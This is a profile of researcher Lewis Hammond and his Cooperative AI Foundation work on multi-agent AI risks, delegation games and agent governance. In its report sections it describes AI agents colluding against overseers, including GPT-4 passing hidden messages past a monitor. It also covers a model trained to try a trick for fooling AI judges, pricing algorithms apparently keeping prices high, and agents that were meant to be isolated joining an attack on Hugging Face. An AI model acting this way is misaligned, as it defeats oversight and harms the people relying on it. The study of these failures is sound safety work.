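Hammond's University of Oxford page lists a bachelor's degree in mathematics and philosophy from the University of Warwick and a master's in artificial intelligence from the University of Edinburgh. He then began a doctorate in computer science at Oxford. His supervisors were Michael Wooldridge, Alessandro Abate and Julian Gutierrez, according to the biography on the Foresight Institute's page about one of his talks, *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*.

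It is unclear whether he has finished the doctorate. In December 2023 he said he was "finishing up" in a talk called *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, 2023), which has the same title as the later report. His undated EA Forum profile calls him a doctoral candidate. His Oxford page does not mention a completed doctorate, but this is weak evidence because the page still lists him as an affiliate of the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre that closed in April 2024. In February 2025 he still gave Oxford as his second affiliation, after CAIF.

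Hammond was a summer fellow at the Center on Long-Term Risk in 2021. He also held a fellowship at the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that supports work on emerging technologies, while he was CAIF's acting executive director, according to the institute's *Introduction to Cooperative AI*. The Centre for the Governance of AI, whose president is CAIF trustee Allan Dafoe, still listed Hammond as an affiliate in 2026.

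### What the research director does

Hammond works on research, grantmaking and strategy for CAIF. He leads research projects and edits the results. CAIF's plans for 2025 included tests of how AI agents behave around other agents, and a paper on its contest for cooperative language-model agents. According to CAIF, the contest drew 878 entries, 15 of which beat the organisers' best agent.

Hammond belonged to the Executive Team that made the final decision on small grants in 2024. He therefore helps to set out which research questions matter and to decide who gets money to study them. Christian Schroeder de Witt, a co-author of the 2025 report, acknowledged CAIF funding in it. Such overlap is normal for a small research funder, but an applicant who thinks Hammond's priorities are wrong might reasonably worry about it. The main safeguards are the outside reviewers and the trustees' vote on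 larger grants.

Hammond's reasons for doing this work go further than CAIF's legal purposes. He wrote on a page of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with dangers from advanced technology, that he wants to have the greatest possible positive impact on humanity, including future generations. He thinks AI systems broadly more capable than people "may pose an existential risk", meaning a threat to humanity's survival or long-term future. CAIF's legal purposes refer to research, education, and public safety and health, but not to existential risk or future generations.

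Like CAIF, Hammond thinks that making each AI system safe on its own is not enough. Most AI safety research considers only one system and one person, according to the announcement of his talk *Introduction to Cooperative AI*. Both the 2025 report and the paper on delegation start from this point.

### Three ways for groups of AI systems to fail

The report began with conversations in 2023 between CAIF and the UK government's AI Safety Taskforce, which later became the AI Security Institute. Hammond and colleagues sort failures by the agents' goals and by whether people want the agents to cooperate.

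| Failure | The agents' goals | What people want | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscoordination | The same | Cooperation | The agents choose actions that don't fit together |
| Conflict | Different, but partly overlapping | Cooperation | The agents miss an outcome that would help some and hurt none |
| Collusion | Usually different | Competition | The agents cooperate at someone else's expense |

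The definition of conflict is broader than the everyday one. It covers wars and lawsuits, but also fishing crews that empty a lake because none wants to be the first to catch less.

Hammond and his co-authors expect miscoordination to become less of a problem as AI systems get better at communicating. They are more worried about conflict and collusion, which could get worse as the systems improve. A more capable agent may be better at pursuing a goal that clashes with other people's interests.

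They ran a small experiment on miscoordination. They trained one copy of GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI language model, to move right for an ambulance, as American drivers do, and another to move left, following Indian rules. The two copies blocked the ambulance in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without this training. Because the training in effect built in the disagreement, the result shows how such a failure could happen but not how often it would.

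The paper's evidence on conflict comes from other people's experiments. In one, Piatti and colleagues had 15 language models manage shared resources such as a fishing lake. The best models kept the resource from collapsing only 54% of the time.

Some of the evidence on collusion comes from German petrol stations, which began to adopt price-setting algorithms widely in 2017. Profit margins then rose by 9% at stations that had competitors, and by 28% in markets with just two stations. The authors think this strongly suggests that the algorithms learned to keep prices high. But nobody saw the algorithms agree on prices, and they were much simpler than the advanced agents the report is about.

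Hammond led the section on collusion, which makes an argument relevant to AI safety in general. Many plans for controlling powerful AI use one AI system to check another, and these plans fail if the two systems cooperate against the people in charge. In an experiment by Motwani and colleagues, GPT-4 got hidden messages past an equally capable overseer 26% of the time, while the older GPT-2 never succeeded.

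### The seven risk factors

The authors also describe seven mechanisms that can lead to these failures. The examples below come from the report.

| Risk factor | How it causes trouble | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | Some agents know things that others don't | A trading agent learned to manipulate a financial benchmark for profit |
| Network effects | Small errors spread and grow | After eight AI rewrites of news articles, correct answers about their contents fell from about 96% to under 60% |
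| Selection pressures | Training or competition rewards bad behaviour | Populations of different language models became more or less cooperative over simulated generations |
| Destabilising dynamics | Agents react to each other in a feedback loop | The "flash crash" of US share prices in 2010 |
| Commitment and trust | Agents can't make believable promises, or bind themselves to dangerous threats | Weapons that retaliate automatically |
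| Emergent agency | A group has abilities or goals that none of its members has | Several agents each carry out one harmless-looking step in making a dangerous chemical |
| Multi-agent security | Groups create new ways to attack and be attacked | A strong, careful model and a weak, careless one together wrote insecure code 43% of the time; alone, each managed under 3% |

The authors acknowledge that these categories overlap. For example, two countries' military AI systems might get into a conflict because each misjudges the other's strength. A feedback loop could then escalate the conflict, and a lack of trust could prevent a settlement. The list is more useful as a checklist than as a theory, since a regulator could not use it to work out which of the seven is most likely to cause harm.

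### How strong the evidence is

The report has 13 case studies, including three new experiments. In one, researchers trained a small language model on 120 invented documents that mentioned a trick for fooling AI judges, then asked it to write film reviews that would get high scores. Although nobody had asked it to cheat, the model tried the trick in about 4% of cases when told that another AI would do the scoring. It never did so when told that a person would.

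The evidence shows that most of these mechanisms are possible and that a few already operate outside the laboratory. It is much weaker on how likely or severe the harm would be. The paper does not estimate either, and calls for better ways to measure both. The idea that groups of simple AI systems could develop goals of their own rests mostly on argument and, according to the paper, is hard to test even in toy settings with the systems of the time.

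They also wrote in February 2025 that most of the risks had "not yet emerged", but this dated quickly. In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to an investigation that the evaluator METR published in August. This incident is much closer to what the report warned about than its experiments with GPT-3.5 were, although it does not support all seven factors equally.

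Detailed published criticism of the report is hard to find, as is any reply by Hammond to such criticism. The report acknowledges that it looks at the risks mainly from a technical angle and "almost entirely" leaves out the benefits of having many AI agents, such as greater reliability and help with human cooperation. A policymaker would need to know those benefits before deciding, for example, whether to restrict such systems.

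### Whose report it is

Hammond led and edited the report and contributed to every section. The authors state that none of them, including Hammond, necessarily endorses all of it, and that it does not necessarily represent the views of CAIF, its trustees or its funders.

Even so, the report's contributors have close ties to CAIF. Jesse Clifton, who became a trustee four months later, helped to organise the report and co-led the section on conflict. Gillian Hadfield, already a trustee, gave advice. Five of CAIF's seven current advisers are also authors: Jakob Foerster, Edward Hughes, Joel Leibo, Vincent Conitzer and Kate Larson. CAIF published the report as its first technical report and promoted its main conclusion without the disclaimer's caution, writing in *New Report* (2025) that it "shows the need" to extend safety research beyond single systems. Hammond, Hadfield and Foerster took part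 in a seminar about the report in June 2025, which CAIF advertised in its post *Updates in Cooperative AI*.

In 2024, before the report was finished, CAIF joined the consultation on a Code of Practice that helps developers of general-purpose AI models comply with the European Union's AI Act. CAIF presented a shortened draft of the report and won places in the working groups on classifying risks and on reducing them. According to CAIF, later versions of the Code included most of its suggested additions on multi-agent risks.

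This would be a real success for such a small charity, but the account is CAIF's own. CAIF did not list the additions or explain which ones remained in the final Code. The consultation also had many participants, so it is difficult to know whether any one of them caused a change.

### Faithful agents and bad outcomes

*Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) expresses part of the same argument mathematically. In a delegation game, each person (the "principal") hands a decision to one AI agent, and the agents' choices together determine what every principal gets. Hammond came up with the initial direction, and Oliver Sourbut proved most of the main bounds.

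An agent may fail to do what its own principal wants, which is a problem of control, or agents may fail to work well with each other, which is a problem of cooperation. Either problem can come from bad alignment, meaning that preferences differ, or from a lack of capability.

Suppose Ann and Ben each send an AI agent to work on a joint project. Each agent can do its share of the work (cooperate) or leave it to the other (defect). Ann's payoff comes first in each cell.

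| | Ben's agent cooperates | Ben's agent defects |
|---|---|---|
| Ann's agent cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Ann's agent defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. If Ben's agent cooperates, Ann's agent can get her 5 by defecting and only 3 by cooperating. If Ben's agent defects, Ann's can get her 1 by defecting and nothing by cooperating. Ann's agent therefore defects whatever Ben's does, and Ben's agent defects for the same reason. Ann and Ben get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each if both agents had cooperated.

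Neither agent has disobeyed or made a mistake. Each scores 1 for both alignment with its principal and individual capability, on the scale from 0 to 1 that Sourbut and colleagues use. The failure is entirely in cooperation, which the researchers assess with two more measures.

Collective capability measures how far the agents get from the worst stable outcome towards the best possible one. An outcome is stable (a Nash equilibrium) if no agent can do better by changing only its own choice. An outcome's value is the average of the agents' payoffs, so the stable outcome here is worth 1 and the best is worth 3. The agents stay at 1, so their collective capability is 0. If they could sign a binding contract to share the work, they would reach 3 and score 1.

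The authors also prove an upper limit on how much the principals can lose. When control is perfect and both agents weigh payoffs on the same scale as their principals, the limit is:

(1 − collective capability) × (best average − worst stable average)

For Ann and Ben this gives (1 − 0) × (3 − 1) = 2, which is exactly the average loss.

Collective alignment measures how similar the agents' preferences are. It would be 1 if Ann and Ben wanted exactly the same thing, and 0 if every gain for one were an equal loss for the other. The formula from the paper's experiments gives about 0.08 for this game. The score is low because each side can gain a lot by exploiting the other. This low alignment also explains why they can't both get their ideal result, an average of 5.

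Less faithful agents would serve Ann and Ben better here. If both agents tried to maximise the total, both would cooperate and each person would get 3. But Ann would be foolish to switch to such an agent alone, because Ben's faithful agent would defect and leave her with nothing. This makes the problem hard to solve by improving agents one at a time.

In this example, Ann and Ben lose 2 out of a possible range of 5, or 40%. The range runs from an average of 0, if each could get their worst payoff, to 5. Sourbut and colleagues prove that in other games with two agents and two choices, the share lost can come arbitrarily close to 100%, even with perfect control.

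They conclude that solving all four problems is, in general, necessary and sufficient for good outcomes. However, even perfect agents may not produce the highest total for their principals if the agents give one person's interests more weight than they should. The result would still be efficient, in that nobody could gain without someone else losing, but it might be unfair.

Hammond and his co-authors tested their theory on randomly generated games, not real AI products, and the principals did better as each of the four scores rose. They also found that alignment is much easier to estimate from data than capability, because judging how well the agents could do requires seeing them act both alone and together. Each person in the model has exactly one agent and cannot step in, so the model fits a fully automated negotiation better than an assistant that asks before it acts.

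### Causal models of games

Hammond has also worked on causal games, which he and others set out in 2023. A causal model is a diagram of what influences what, and researchers use it to predict the effects of a change. In a causal game, some parts of the diagram are decisions by agents with their own goals, who may respond to the change. For example, the effects of a cap on auction bids depend on whether bidders learn of it before choosing their strategies.

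In the 2025 report, Hammond and colleagues suggest that future research could use causal games to detect goals that belong to a group of AI systems rather than to any one member.

### Governing AI agents in 2026

The clearest public example of Hammond's work in 2026 is a seminar on the governance of interacting AI agents, held on 10 September. It built on a workshop earlier that year in Paris, where CAIF and the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, brought together 40 experts. CAIF published a memo from the workshop on 2 September. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Memo* (2026) describes five areas for action:

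- Identify: give agents standard IDs, so that people can trace who is responsible for them.
- Evaluate: test how agents behave with other agents, including whether they collude.
- Monitor: watch agents continuously and contain problems automatically, at the speed of AI systems.
- Report: record incidents before they grow into wider failures.
- Incentivise: use legal liability, insurance and purchasing rules to reward responsible behaviour.

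Much of this continues earlier work. The 2025 report already discussed agent IDs, tests with several agents, incident reporting and liability. The Centre for the Governance of AI also lists *IDs for AI Systems* and *Visibility into AI Agents* among Hammond's publications. The memo focuses more on who should act, which the 2025 report covered only briefly.

Hammond's own view of the five proposals is less clear. CAIF's post about the memo does not mention him, and Marta Bieńkiewicz signed it. CAIF's pages also list different speakers for the seminar. The homepage lists Hammond, Bieńkiewicz and Elham Tabassi of Brookings, while CAIF's *When AI Agents Meet* (2026) lists Hammond and four experts from other organisations. Only Hammond is on both lists, and neither page reports what he said.

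Two other CAIF staff members, Fernández Ashman and Bieńkiewicz, argued in *A Wakeup Call for Governance of Multiagent AI Interactions* that Europe could lead the world in setting up rules and infrastructure for AI agents, given the lack of regulation in the UK and the uncertainty in the United States. Hammond did not co-write the article, and there is no evidence that he shares its view of Europe's role.
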